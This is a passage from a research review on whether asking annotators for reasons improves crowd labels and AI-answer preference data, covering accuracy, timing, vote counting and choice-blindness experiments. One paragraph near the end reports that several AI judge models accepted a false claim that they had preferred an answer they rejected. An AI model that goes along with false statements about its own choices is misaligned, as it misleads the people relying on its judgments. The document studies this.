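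In a later study, *Crowd vs. Expert*, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2018) collected about 25,000 judgments on 5,000 combinations of page and topic, and the same filtering made the results less accurate. The researchers suggest that differences between the studies might be responsible but don't identify which. Overlap could mislead if, for example, two hurried workers both copy the opening paragraph while a careful one finds the relevant sentence halfway down and matches nobody.

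The failure is evidence against using reasons this way, but it doesn't settle whether requiring them makes people more careful. The 2018 project asked for reasons throughout, so it didn't repeat the comparison between 65% and 80%. It did find that many disagreements between the crowd and the assessors came from the assessors' mistakes, so "accuracy" in this research means agreement with a person who can be wrong. The answer key was reasonably reliable at least in the original experiment, where one of the researchers judged 200 pages without seeing it and agreed with it on 95%.

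### Reasons in people's own words

Experiments with free-text reasons have found less effect on accuracy. *MicroTalk* (Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues, 2016) asked workers whether a sentence showed that a named person had lived in a particular place. Being born in a city or working there didn't count as having lived there, but holding national office did count as having lived in the country. Workers needed a good record on Mechanical Turk, then went through training and had to get at least three of five gold questions right. The experiment used sentences that earlier workers had found especially hard.

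Fifty-one workers simply answered ten questions, and 59% of their answers were right. Another 116 gave an answer, typed a reason for it, read an argument for the opposite answer, and could then change their minds. Their first answers were right 66% of the time, and their final answers were right 71% of the time.

The seven-point gain in first answers is what you would expect if having to explain made people more careful. But these workers had also read a counterargument after each question, so they could pick up a rule from one sentence and apply it to the next. The researchers had promised them a bonus of five cents for every high-quality argument and another five for each correct final answer. Any of this could have helped. Similar shares of both groups dropped out, but Drapeau and colleagues say they can't exclude a difference in who stayed, or tell how much of the total gain came from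 justifying and how much from reconsidering. (They also report that their full workflow beat plain voting at equal cost.)

Their other results are a reason not to judge an answer by how well someone defends it. In an early prototype, bad arguments persuaded almost as many workers to drop a right answer as good arguments persuaded to drop a wrong one. In a later test, workers changed their answer 46% of the time after reading an argument written by the researchers, and 20% of the time after reading one by another worker. But the changes that followed the researchers' arguments were no more likely to be towards the right answer.

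Workers who wrote more complex reasons made better use of counterarguments. Their accuracy rose from 63%, about the same as everyone else's, to 78%. Workers could also give a poor reason for a correct answer. When asked whether a sentence showed that President Bush had lived in the United States, one worker replied, "I lived through that disaster", although workers had been told to go by the sentence alone.

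*Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) compared live discussion with a single counterargument on the same task. Discussion improved on workers' first answers by 16.7 points, and the single counterargument by 6.8. The experiment was also a small, incidental test of required reasons, because workers in the discussion group had to justify every answer, while those in the other group had to do so only when nobody else had given the same answer. The two groups' first answers were about equally accurate.

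Chen and colleagues treat this only as a sign that they had recruited similar people, and it shouldn't be taken as much more than that. They ran the discussion group in three batches of 9 to 16 people and compared each batch with the same 12 people in the other group. With groups this small, they could easily have missed a seven-point benefit.

*Revolt* (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017) addresses a different problem, incomplete guidelines. If a company wants pictures of cats and its guidelines don't mention cartoons, conscientious workers will disagree, and screening out poor workers won't help. In *Revolt*, workers labelled items, explained their labels when they disagreed, and then looked at each other's explanations. Kutlu and colleagues cite this work as finding that justifications alone did not increase accuracy. That is weak evidence against requiring reasons, because workers explained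 a label only after they had given it and someone else had disagreed, and because being more careful could not have told them whether the company wanted cartoons.

### Why some experiments found more than others

| Experiment | Screening of workers | Who had to give a reason | Accuracy of first judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutlu and colleagues | None | One group, by copying an excerpt | 65% without, 80% with |
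| Drapeau and colleagues | Work record, training, gold questions | One group, in free text | 59% without, 66% with |
| Chen and colleagues | Work record, training, quiz, gold questions | One group always and the other sometimes, in free text | No clear difference |

The simplest explanation is that requiring reasons helps when annotators would otherwise be careless. An open task paying five cents attracts people who click without reading, and requiring them to copy text either makes them read or drives them away. Chen and colleagues admitted only workers who had answered all their gold questions correctly, which already excluded most of the careless workers whom the requirement might have helped.

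Whether giving a reason helps also depends on the kind of mistake. Most people can tell whether a page is about adopting dogs if they look at it carefully. But someone who doesn't know that national office counts as residence will get the sentence wrong however hard they try, and will then write a sincere explanation of the wrong answer. In *Revolt*, the workers weren't mistaken, because the guidelines hadn't settled the question.

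These experiments don't show that requiring an excerpt improves accuracy and requiring free text doesn't, because none of them gave similar workers the same task and changed only the form of the reason. The 15 points and the 7 points come from different crowds doing different tasks, so the gap between them could have nothing to do with copying excerpts. Excerpts may still work better, since a plausible one is harder to fake than a stock phrase.

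### What this suggests for comparisons of AI answers

All these experiments had a presumed right answer, and workers judged one item at a time. Annotators comparing two chatbot answers often have no agreed way to weigh one against the other. Existing preference datasets offer little evidence on whether giving reasons improves these comparisons. HelpSteer3, for example, asked for an explanation of every judgment, so we can't tell what the same annotators would have chosen without giving one.

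Requiring a reason seems most likely to help when one answer contains an error that an attentive person would notice. In the pasta example, it could make an annotator who is skimming read as far as the false claim about salt. But it wouldn't help an annotator who reads the claim and believes it, just as it didn't help workers who didn't know the rule about national office.

Requiring an excerpt also constrains people less when they compare two answers. On the search task, one passage could be enough to determine the right judgment. But with the pasta answers, someone who never reached the sentence about salt can honestly highlight the good explanation of air pressure and choose the wrong answer. Asking for the worst passage in each answer might better test whether they read both, although some answers have no obvious worst passage.

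On questions of taste, it isn't clear what "more accurate" would mean. Schaekermann et al. (2018) object that earlier work of this kind, including Drapeau and colleagues', concentrated on correctness and assumed that people could resolve every disagreement. If one annotator likes brief answers and another likes detailed ones, there may be nothing to resolve. Requiring a reason could still change what they choose, because "more detailed" is easier to defend than "I just liked it". The annotators might then agree more often while reporting their preferences less faithfully. A rise in kappa would therefore be ambiguous here, though on the search task it looks like an improvement.

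The age of the evidence also matters. Kittur's rule relied on cheats having to do the faking themselves, and the 15-point gain came from crowd workers who had no chatbot to pick out a suitable passage for them.

A fair test on AI answers would be relatively easy to run. A company could take pairs in which experts have confirmed that the more attractive answer contains an error, and count how often annotators choose the accurate one. One group would only choose, a second would know from the start that it had to give reasons, and a third would unexpectedly be asked for reasons after its last choice. The company would assign people to groups only after they had accepted the job, pay every group the same hourly rate, and report how many people left each group. The third group wouldn't choose any better than the first, but its reasons would show what people write when they weren't expecting to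 explain themselves.

If giving reasons raised the share of correct choices from 70% to 75%, detecting the difference four times out of five would take about 1,250 independent judgments per group. But each annotator would judge many pairs, and some annotators are better than others, so the judgments wouldn't be independent. With 20 pairs per person and modest differences between people, each group would need about 2,500 judgments from 125 people. That is fewer than the 3,500 ratings McDonnell and colleagues collected for each version of their task, at five cents each.

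## How much time do reasons take, and would more labels be a better buy?

Even if giving reasons makes annotators more accurate, a company could spend the same money on more judgments instead. Which is the better buy depends partly on how long it takes to give a reason. Published measurements of this extra time range from almost nothing to several times as long as the judgment takes.

### One study, two readings

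Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, proposed collecting excerpts as annotators' reasons and using them as training data. Later papers disagree about how much effort the study found this added. Kutlu and colleagues say reasons doubled the annotation time in that study. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, cite it as evidence that reasons add "little additional burden".

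In the original study, two of the authors and two paid students labelled 50 film reviews as positive or negative, highlighted supporting phrases in another 50 whose labels they already knew, and did both for a third set of 50.

| Annotator | Time to label one review | Phrases marked per review | Time with reasons, compared with labelling alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student A1 | 62 s | 5.0 | 1.6 times |
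| Student A2 | 28 s | 10.1 | 4.5 times |
| Author AX | 37 s | 6.5 | 1.9 times |
| Author AY | 104 s | 11.4 | 2.4 times |

Zaidan and colleagues describe this as roughly double the time for every annotator except A2, and call it a low overhead given how many phrases people marked. Kutlu and colleagues report the doubling, while CH-Wang and colleagues, who share an author (Jason Eisner) with the original paper, repeat only that the overhead is low. A budget should use the measured increase in time.

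Skimming would explain A2's result. The reviews averaged about 4 kilobytes, or roughly 700 words, which is too many to read in 28 seconds, so A2 must have been skimming. That worked well enough on this task, since all four annotators labelled at least 92% of the reviews correctly. Finding ten phrases to highlight would have forced A2 to read much more of the text.

Marking phrases was fairly quick, adding between 5 and 13 seconds per phrase if the reviews in each batch were about equally long. Asking for one phrase instead of ten would take much less time. Zaidan and colleagues call their own task almost a worst case, because people marked so many phrases to support a single yes-or-no label.

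### From short reviews to long answers

Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *ER-TEST*, timed 178 Mechanical Turk workers on 200 short film reviews. Labelling took 141 seconds per review, highlighting the words that supported a given label took 110, and doing both took 263, again nearly double the time for labelling alone. But 141 seconds is a very long time to decide whether a short review is positive, and longer than any of Zaidan's annotators needed for a full-length one. Workers probably spent some of that time reading instructions, or doing something else with the task open in a browser tab.

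CH-Wang and colleagues timed a task much closer to preference annotation, in which annotators compared two long AI answers to a deliberately difficult question about a document. Ranking alone took 419 seconds per pair. Ranking, highlighting good and bad passages, and ticking boxes to say what was good or bad about them took 455 seconds, only 9% longer. The researchers suggest that people who rank such answers carefully have already noticed most of what they would highlight.

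That is plausible, but the marking itself must have taken longer than 36 seconds. On average, annotators highlighted about ten passages per pair and ticked about forty boxes, which would leave about 0.7 seconds per action. Marking faults as they went may have saved annotators from rereading both answers before they chose. Differences in practice, or in the pairs that people happened to get, could also have hidden some of the extra time.

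At the other extreme, 32 professional annotators in *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared AI answers, taking just under a minute per pair. They then watched a replay of their on-screen actions and explained their thinking aloud. This added 4.6 to 5.1 minutes, so an explained comparison took about six times as long as a plain one. The researchers wanted enough detail to simulate each annotator's judgments, and few companies would need that much detail for every pair.

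### When is a reason cheap?

These results suggest that giving a reason adds proportionally little time when the judgment already requires close reading, but proportionally much more when the judgment is quick. The slow comparisons in CH-Wang's study and the quick ones in He's both fit this pattern. Some of the pattern is arithmetic, though. A 30-second reason doubles the time for a 30-second judgment but adds only 7% to a 419-second one, even if judging and explaining share no work.

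A better test of whether labelling and giving reasons share work is whether doing both at once is faster than doing them separately. Zaidan's annotators were 4% to 38% faster when they did both at once. Joshi's workers were about 5% slower, perhaps because a short review takes so little reading that there is hardly any to share.

Kutlu's experienced workers don't fit the rule, since giving a reason added only two seconds to a 27-second rating. They had to copy only one excerpt, so the amount annotators must provide seems to matter as well as the difficulty of the judgment. Practice also helped. Over these workers' first 20 tasks, plain ratings sped up quickly and ratings with reasons more slowly, until the two took about the same time. A company whose annotators each do only a few items would pay more per reason.

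Asking for reasons probably won't improve judgments much if it adds almost no time because annotators were already reading closely. If it adds a lot of time, as it did for A2, that may be because it stopped the annotator skimming. In Kutlu's search task, reasons seem to have improved judgments a lot while adding little time, but the timings come only from the task's most experienced workers.

### What the clock leaves out

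People can work harder without taking longer. He et al. acknowledge that they didn't measure fatigue with a workload survey such as the NASA-TLX, which asks people how demanding a task felt. An annotator who takes 455 seconds on a pair instead of 419 might notice little difference or might end up exhausted.

Average times also depend on which records the researchers keep. CH-Wang and colleagues removed unusually long times to exclude breaks and distractions. This is standard practice, but if explaining a difficult pair makes people need a break, the break should count as part of the time the explanation takes. People who quit can also make the average too low. Data from the same workers across 20 tasks show that they did speed up, but not how long the task would have taken people who quit after three.

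Some steps take the same amount of time however many items an annotator labels. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), annotators labelled texts for harm, and some had a separate step in the session that drew out their relevant life experience. The median session lasted 51.4 minutes with this step and 43.8 without it, but the time per item didn't rise. The researchers project that faster labelling would make up for the extra time after about 48 items, but this relies on a small, statistically unclear gain in speed and assumes that annotators don't get tired.

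A reason that a reviewer checks also takes up the reviewer's time, which none of these timings include.

### Seven plain labels or one explained label

Suppose each item has one right answer, several annotators judge it, and the company takes the majority verdict. If the annotators make mistakes independently, one can easily calculate how many plain labels it takes to match the accuracy of one explained label.

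Take the large gain on the search task, where reasons raised accuracy from 65% to 80%. Three plain labels would give a majority that is right 72% of the time, five would give 76%, and seven would give 80%. One explained label is therefore worth about seven plain ones, and would be a bargain even at six times the price. (In the actual experiment, five plain votes reached 84%, so the exchange rate was lower than this. But reasons took so little extra time that they were still the better buy.)

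Now suppose that reasons raise accuracy only from 75% to 78%, and that an explained label takes two-thirds longer. The company can buy three explained labels or five plain ones for the same money. The explained labels give 87.6% accuracy and the plain ones 89.6%, so the company should buy plain labels.

The table shows how accurate explained labels would have to be to break even, for annotators who are right 75% of the time without giving reasons.

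| Time for an explained label | Plain labels for the price of three explained ones | Accuracy of the plain majority | Accuracy each explained label needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a plain label | 3 | 84.4% | 75% |
| 1.67 times as long | 5 | 89.6% | 80% |
| 2.33 times as long | 7 | 92.9% | 84% |
| 3 times as long | 9 | 95.1% | 87% |

If giving reasons doubles the time, as it roughly did for most of Zaidan's annotators, the reasons need to add between five and nine percentage points to be a better use of that time than more labels. If they add only 9% to the time, almost any real improvement is worth the extra time.

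Asking for reasons compares better with collecting more labels when annotators start out less accurate, because extra votes that are only slightly better than chance add little. In the experiment by Drapeau and colleagues, having to justify an answer was associated with a rise in accuracy from 59% to 66%. If justifying an answer took two-thirds more time, three justified answers would take as long as five plain ones. A majority vote would still be right more often with the three justified answers (73%) than with the five plain ones (67%).

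### What happened on a fixed budget

Drapeau and colleagues report that, on a fixed budget, asking people to justify their answers and letting them reconsider gives higher accuracy than collecting more labels. They paid five cents for each answer, each justification and each chance to reconsider after reading a counterargument, then simulated spending up to $1.20 per question. Accuracy never rose above 65% with labels alone but reached 84% with the full process. Kutlu and colleagues mistakenly cite the study as evidence that collecting more labels gives higher accuracy.

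The 84% comes from a version that kept only workers who had written complex justifications during training. Without this filter, the full process only matched plain labels at 30 cents, the price of six plain answers. The budget also excluded the cost of training and testing workers, which matters if a company has to turn many of them away.

In all 20 test sentences, the person had lived in the place, so "true" was always the right answer. A process that just made people readier to say "true" would have looked more accurate. Drapeau and colleagues also never tested justification alone on a fixed budget, so the result can't show whether a company should buy reasons without the counterarguments. The full process took a median of 25 minutes for 20 sentences, against 15 for plain answers, but that time includes reading and reconsidering as well as writing.

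Adding workers beyond the first three or four did not make the plain labels more accurate, because on some sentences most people made the same mistake.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

The calculations above assume that annotators make independent mistakes. Suppose instead that they are right 85% of the time on four-fifths of pairs but only 35% of the time on the rest, which are traps, such as a charming answer with a false claim about salt. Their average accuracy is still 75%, as in the example above, but a majority of five is right 83% of the time instead of 90%. A majority of a thousand would be right about 80% of the time, because it would get nearly every ordinary pair right and nearly every trap wrong.

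*Odds Law* (2026) proves the general result. As a group grows, the chance that its majority is wrong approaches the share of cases in which some common cause makes the members more likely to be wrong than right. The paper also gives a formula for how many independent votes a group is worth, in terms of how steady its vote share is:

effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *c*)

Here *n* is the number of voters and *c* is the correlation between their errors. In the trap example *c* is about 0.21, so five annotators are equivalent to 2.7 independent votes, and adding more annotators could never raise that above 4.7.

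*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the same formula to nine AI models judging how pairs of sentences were logically related. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. If annotators increasingly consult chatbots, their errors may also be correlated, and a company that pays five people for their opinions may get fewer than five independent ones.

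Shared mistakes can also reverse the earlier conclusion against reasons. Suppose requiring a reason raises accuracy on the traps from 35% to 50% and changes nothing else. Average accuracy rises from 75% to 78%, as before, and an explained label still takes two-thirds longer, so three explained labels take as long as five plain ones. But the three explained labels now give 85% accuracy, and the five plain ones 83%. If the same three-point gain came entirely from the ordinary pairs, the two options would be practically tied.

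A company needs to know which mistakes annotators avoid by giving reasons, as well as how many. A pilot study could compare the gain in accuracy on pairs that most annotators get wrong with the gain on the rest.

### Buying training data instead of votes

A developer training a model may not need five votes on the same item, and could instead spend the money on new items or on reasons that the model can learn from directly.

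*Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) argues that reasons are the better buy for training image classifiers. It puts the cost of a label at 1.2 cents and the cost of marking the important region of an image at 3.6 cents, and finds that models given both need between a third and a tenth as many images as models given only labels. But if the developer pays for the label and the region separately, each image costs 4.8 cents. The total cost would then rise by a third if the model needed a third as many images, and fall by 60% if it needed a tenth as many.

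Joshi and colleagues started with 1,000 labelled film reviews and compared adding reasons to them with labelling new reviews, for equal amounts of annotation time. Adding reasons to about 16 reviews took half an hour and helped the model on unfamiliar kinds of reviews about as much as labelling some 600 new ones, which took 24 hours. The difference is so large partly because small batches of new labels made the model slightly worse at first, possibly because they came from different annotators than the original data. With 48 hours of annotation, new labels produced larger improvements. The researchers recommend adding reasons to existing data when annotation time is limited, and labelling new examples, with or without reasons, when there is more time.

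## Are the stated reasons the ones that drove the choice?

An annotator can compare two answers carefully and explain the choice in good faith, yet still be wrong about what decided it. Companies that pay for explanations usually hope to learn why people prefer one answer to another, so such mistakes could waste their money. Since the 1970s, psychologists have designed tests to expose mistaken explanations, and one of these tests has now found them among people comparing AI answers.

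### Four identical pairs of stockings

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a supposed consumer survey in which 52 passers-by examined four pairs of nylon stockings, said which was the best quality, and explained why. The four pairs were identical. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied that it could have mattered when the interviewer asked. (The researchers found this by accident, after trying and failing to influence shoppers with the smell of the garments.)

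Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often can't observe what causes their judgments, so they name a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would. In another of their studies, 152 students read a harrowing scene from a novel, some in a version without a description of a baby's messy crib. Leaving out the description made no detectable difference to how moving students found the scene. But 86% of those who had read the description said it had added to the impact, and those who hadn't read it predicted much the same effect.

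On this theory, people explain their choices correctly when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible, such as a glaring factual error. They get it wrong when the cause is something nobody thinks of as a reason. An annotator is unlikely to write "I chose A because it was on the left", and one who was swayed by length will probably mention detail or thoroughness instead. A side bias would therefore show up in a count of left and right clicks but not in the written reasons.

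The stockings are an extreme case, though. Shoppers had no real difference to report, and the question assumed that one pair was best. Nisbett and Wilson say they picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, and they acknowledge that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They also say their studies can't show that people are never right.

A philosophical article, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), objects that sceptics confuse a decision process with whatever caused it. A shopper who says the last pair felt smoother may be describing the decision accurately, even if the feeling came from the pair's position. An annotator may truthfully report that B seemed more helpful without knowing that B's length created that impression. The report would be honest, but a developer still couldn't use it to learn which feature of B to keep.

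### Swapped photographs

The stockings study could show only that the group had overlooked an influence on its choices. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to detect mistaken explanations from individuals. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had just rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

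People noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and at most 26% when everything they said later is counted. Swaps between very different faces were no easier to spot than swaps between similar ones. The researchers named the effect choice blindness.

Most people explained the choice they hadn't made. Some mentioned features that only the face in their hand had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman, so those reasons can't have driven the choice. Others praised the smile of a solemn-looking woman, so they must have been remembering the face they had preferred. Explanations of false choices were about as long as explanations of real ones, averaging 38 characters against 33, and independent raters found them just as detailed and confident.

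### The same trick with AI answers

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted the trick to preference annotation. Fifty people on Prolific each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset. After each of ten comparisons, they saw one answer by itself on a new page, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and were asked to justify the choice in writing. On four of those ten pages, the answer was the one they had rejected.

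There were 200 swaps, four for each of the 50 people, and 91% drew no objection. Thirty-nine people objected to none of their swaps, and the other 11 objected to 18 of their 44.

Wu then had language models sort the justifications by which answer they described, and checked the results by hand.

| What the person wrote | Number of swaps | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| An objection | 18 | 9% | "This is not the answer I selected" |
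| Details of the answer they had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% | "It went into further details on what Columbus wanted to do" |
| Details of the rejected answer on the page | 42 | 21% | "It provides a clear list of steps" |
| Nothing specific to either answer | 71 | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

The clearest examples of invented reasons are the 42 justifications that describe the rejected answer. One person had chosen an answer that said Lucifer's title "morning star" came from the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which said that Lucifer was a planet, and the person praised it for "specific and accurate information". A reviewer who read only that justification might conclude that the person cares about accuracy.

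The 69 justifications that fit the original choice are more encouraging. They described an answer that was no longer on the screen. Wu treats this as a kind of implicit memory, but people may have had a reason ready and typed it without rereading the page. Either way, the reason seems to date from the time of the choice, so it could have been the real one. Of the 111 justifications that the raters could trace to one answer, 62% fit the answer the person had originally chosen. So the 91% measures how often people failed to object, while a much lower share of justifications, 21%, were demonstrably invented.

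Even that figure is uncertain, because the sorting depended partly on judgment. In a second round, the models reviewed the justifications that seemed to describe the rejected answer and reclassified 13 of them.

The 71 vague justifications are not evidence either way, because they would fit almost any pair and so might have followed a real choice or a false one.

When people didn't notice that their choice had been swapped, they wrote justifications about as long as those for their genuine choices, and took about as long to write them. This makes sense if people usually explain a choice by looking at the answer in front of them and naming something good about it, which takes the same work whether or not they chose that answer. People who noticed nothing wrong also had no reason to hesitate. The software rejected very short or repetitive text, which would have made the lengths more alike.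 A company therefore can't find invented reasons by flagging slow or short justifications.

### How blind were they?

Fifty people is a small sample, and the 200 swaps weren't independent, since each person faced four. Wu calculated the margin of error, from 86% to 94%, as if they were. The true margin must be wider, but it would have to be enormous to change the conclusion that most swaps drew no objection.

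Participants' preferences may have been weak to begin with. Wu's minimum difference between the two answers in a pair was only a little more than 10% of their text, although many pairs will have differed much more. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels on 56.1% of pairs, and guessing would have given 50%. Anthropic's researchers had agreed with those labels about 63% of the time. If attentive participants matched the labels at that rate and the rest guessed, about half of the choices in Wu's study were guesses. Participants who guessed would have had little reason to object when the screen showed the other answer as their choice.

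The layout also made swaps hard to spot. The justification page had no "A" or "B" label and didn't show the other answer, so people had to remember which of two unfamiliar texts they had preferred. Wu acknowledges that professional interfaces often keep both answers in view. An annotator using one of those could easily see which answer the software had marked.

Some people also noticed and kept quiet. Nine of the 39 who never objected described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards, so 20 of the 50 had some idea of what was going on. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) think this kind of silence explains much of the effect. In their first experiment, 41 people chose between pairs of photographs on a computer, which swapped eight of each person's choices. People objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. When the researchers revealed the trick and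 showed them every pair again, they picked out 84% of the swapped ones, with few false alarms. Their pupils had also widened more at swapped photographs than at genuine choices, even when they said nothing.

How often people notice a swap without saying so seems to depend on the experiment. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents reported about 10% of swaps at the time and more than half afterwards. But Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the 2005 experiment had confirmed that people missed the swaps and weren't afraid to speak up. Photographs are probably also easier to remember than a chatbot's paragraphs, so the results from Grassi and colleagues don't show that most of Wu's participants noticed.

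Written reasons are no more trustworthy when people silently notice that the choice they are explaining isn't theirs. Of the ten people in the photograph experiment who never objected, eight said they had given reasons for pictures they hadn't chosen, and nine had assumed that the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. An annotator who worries about pay or a quality score has even more reason to play along with whatever the screen shows.

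### Reasons and clicks are different evidence

People who will defend either answer may still have a real preference. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) asked 88 people to rate 20 faces on a ten-point scale, then showed them three of their ratings altered by three points. People missed about 41% of the alterations. But when the researchers later said that some ratings had been altered and asked for the originals, people gave the altered rating in only 3% of trials, which suggests that they had accepted a false record without losing their original opinion.

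Wu's experiment shows that people can write reasons for the choice shown on the screen instead of the one they made. It doesn't test the choices themselves, because the software stored each click before making the swap and nobody chose again. Showing the same pairs a second time would have tested whether the preferences were stable, as the consistency checks for annotators do.

In a separate experiment connecting the human results to AI training, Wu trained two reward models on HH-RLHF after deliberately reversing some of the labels. The smaller model's accuracy at predicting which answer people preferred fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, and by 4.5 points with 30% reversed. But the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved at about 16% reversed for the smaller model and about 33% for the larger one, so developers who watch only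 accuracy could miss a serious problem in their data.

Part of the shrinking gap is less worrying because the model still prefers the same answer, only with less confidence. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 1 in A's favour means that 73% of annotators should pick A. If 20% of labels are reversed at random, the share favouring A falls to 0.73 × 0.8 + 0.27 × 0.2, or about 64%, which corresponds to a gap of 0.57. In actual training, however, reversing 30% of labels changed the verdict of Wu's smaller model on about a fifth of test pairs. Errors concentrated on the closest pairs did much more damage than the same number spread at random.

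However, the human experiment does not estimate how many labels are wrong in practice. An annotation company normally records the click before asking for the reason, so a confused reason does not change the label. Choice blindness would matter more if a software fault mixed up the labels and the company asked annotators to confirm their recorded choices, because most might confirm the wrong ones. Wu mentions one such fault, a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Nobody found the bug until months after release, and correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

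AI judges were not reliably better. Wu told fifteen language models that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine almost always corrected the mistake, but their own earlier explanations were still in their context. When Wu had the models first give only a choice, without an explanation, four of the fifteen accepted false statements much more often, including DeepSeek-R1, whose acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

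### People can often say which qualities mattered

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on the other side. Participants made 100 choices between imaginary rental homes, each described by nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Afterwards, they said how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers compared these reported weights with the real weights, which they estimated from the choices.

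The stated and estimated weights matched closely. Their correlation averaged 0.80 in one study of about 240 people, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 in a third, where people chose between real films. Many of those choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding such people lowered the averages only to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Participants also described their own weights more accurately than did observers who had seen all their choices. This suggests that participants had more to go on than their own behaviour, contrary to what Nisbett and Wilson might expect.

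These results needn't conflict with the stocking study. Morris and colleagues gave people a short list of sensible attributes, told them the value of each, and asked about many similar choices. Nobody had to report an influence they would have thought absurd, such as position on the screen. An annotator explaining one choice between two long answers has to identify the relevant qualities as well as weigh them.

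So a company might get a truer account by asking annotators, at the end of a batch, how much accuracy, length and tone had influenced their choices overall. If it had measured those qualities in each answer, it could check the annotators' replies as Morris and colleagues did. The check would reveal, for example, an annotator who claimed to ignore length but nearly always chose the longer of two equally accurate answers.

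### Can explaining a preference change it?

A stated reason might misdescribe the choice, and having to give one might also change the choice. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 students' preferences among strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Students who analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with the experts than students who just gave their opinion.

In a second study, 243 students considered which college courses to take. Some analysed their reasons, and others rated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than those of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler suggest that looking for reasons leads people to focus on the wrong criteria, and that rating many attributes makes the options seem more alike. The rating task is worryingly similar to HelpSteer2's procedure, in which annotators gave ten attribute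 ratings before making each comparison.

JoVE, a publisher of filmed experiments, offers teachers a version of the jam study in which students write down their reasons before rating the jams and never hand in what they wrote. Annotators usually choose first, so a reason can affect the choice only if they think about it beforehand, as they may once they know they will be asked for one. Unlike the students, they may also feel accountable to a reviewer.

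The finding is plausible but not secure. A study with 49 people split into two equal groups can reliably detect only a large difference, of around 0.8 standard deviations. Tordesillas and Chaiken (1999), in *Thinking too much or too little*, modified the course experiment to examine what caused the effect, and *Does unconscious thought outperform conscious thought on complex decisions* cites two other papers that found harm from thinking too much. But the same article lists three failed attempts to replicate the related but bolder claim that people make better complex decisions when they don't think about them consciously. Those failures are a reason for caution about this whole line of research, though they don't refute the jam study, which only compared two kinds of deliberate judgment.

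Moving away from the experts may not be bad, since a student who likes a jam that professionals dislike hasn't made a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) concede that a change of attitude isn't harmful in itself and that the new attitude may be better informed. Their argument for harm assumes that people left alone often form satisfactory preferences.

That assumption is reasonable when two answers differ mainly in tone, because having to give a reason could push annotators towards the answer that is easier to defend. It fails for the salt error, which annotators may never notice if they aren't asked for a reason. Asking for reasons could therefore improve comparisons that depend on facts but distort those that are a matter of taste.

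Wu instead recommends having annotators state their criteria before they commit to an answer, because they can't tailor criteria to a choice they haven't made. In the jam study, though, thinking about reasons first made the students' judgments worse. Those students had to improvise their reasons, whereas professional tasters normally work from an agreed list of qualities that they have practised using. Stating criteria first may therefore help people who already know which ones matter, but mislead those who make them up on the spot.

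Wu didn't test the recommendation. If the company supplies the criteria, annotators may well become more consistent, but partly because they are applying the company's preferences instead of reporting their own. That would be more suitable for checking legal advice than for finding out which poem people enjoy.

Writing a reason might also affect later judgments. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that in earlier experiments people came to like a rejected option more after the researcher presented it as their choice. An annotator who has defended A in writing may choose A again when the pair reappears, partly because they remember defending it. Asking for reasons could then make annotators look more consistent on repeated pairs without making their first choices any better.

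### What annotators wrote in 2023

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) is one of the few papers to examine annotators' explanations. It used answers from Alpaca-7B, a small and now very dated language model. One group of Mechanical Turk workers compared pairs of answers, and another scored each answer separately from 1 to 7.

The two formats led to different verdicts on 59% of 500 pairs. In most of these, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The formats produced opposite winners on 14% of all pairs, which is about a third of the pairs where both produced a winner.

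To find out why, the researchers asked new groups to explain their judgments of 100 answers to 50 instructions. In the published examples, people who compared answers tended to write about the differences between them, while people who scored a single answer wrote about its merits and faults. On a simple factual question with one right and one wrong answer, both groups gave much the same explanations.

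The contrast is clearest on an instruction to write a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words about two people, using the word "peeling". The first answer broke some of these rules, and the second, a rambling story about an orange, broke more. People who scored each answer on its own checked it against the rules and gave the first a 4 and the second a 2. But two of the three people who compared the answers preferred the second. One wrote that it managed "to make a riddle out of it" and that the first was "kind of boring in comparison".

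These explanations fit the idea that comparing makes people value entertainment and scoring makes them value obedience, and without them the disagreement would be unexplained. But different people did the two tasks, so some of the contrast may come from the individuals. "Boring in comparison" may also just be what comes to mind when someone has two texts side by side and has to say how they differ.

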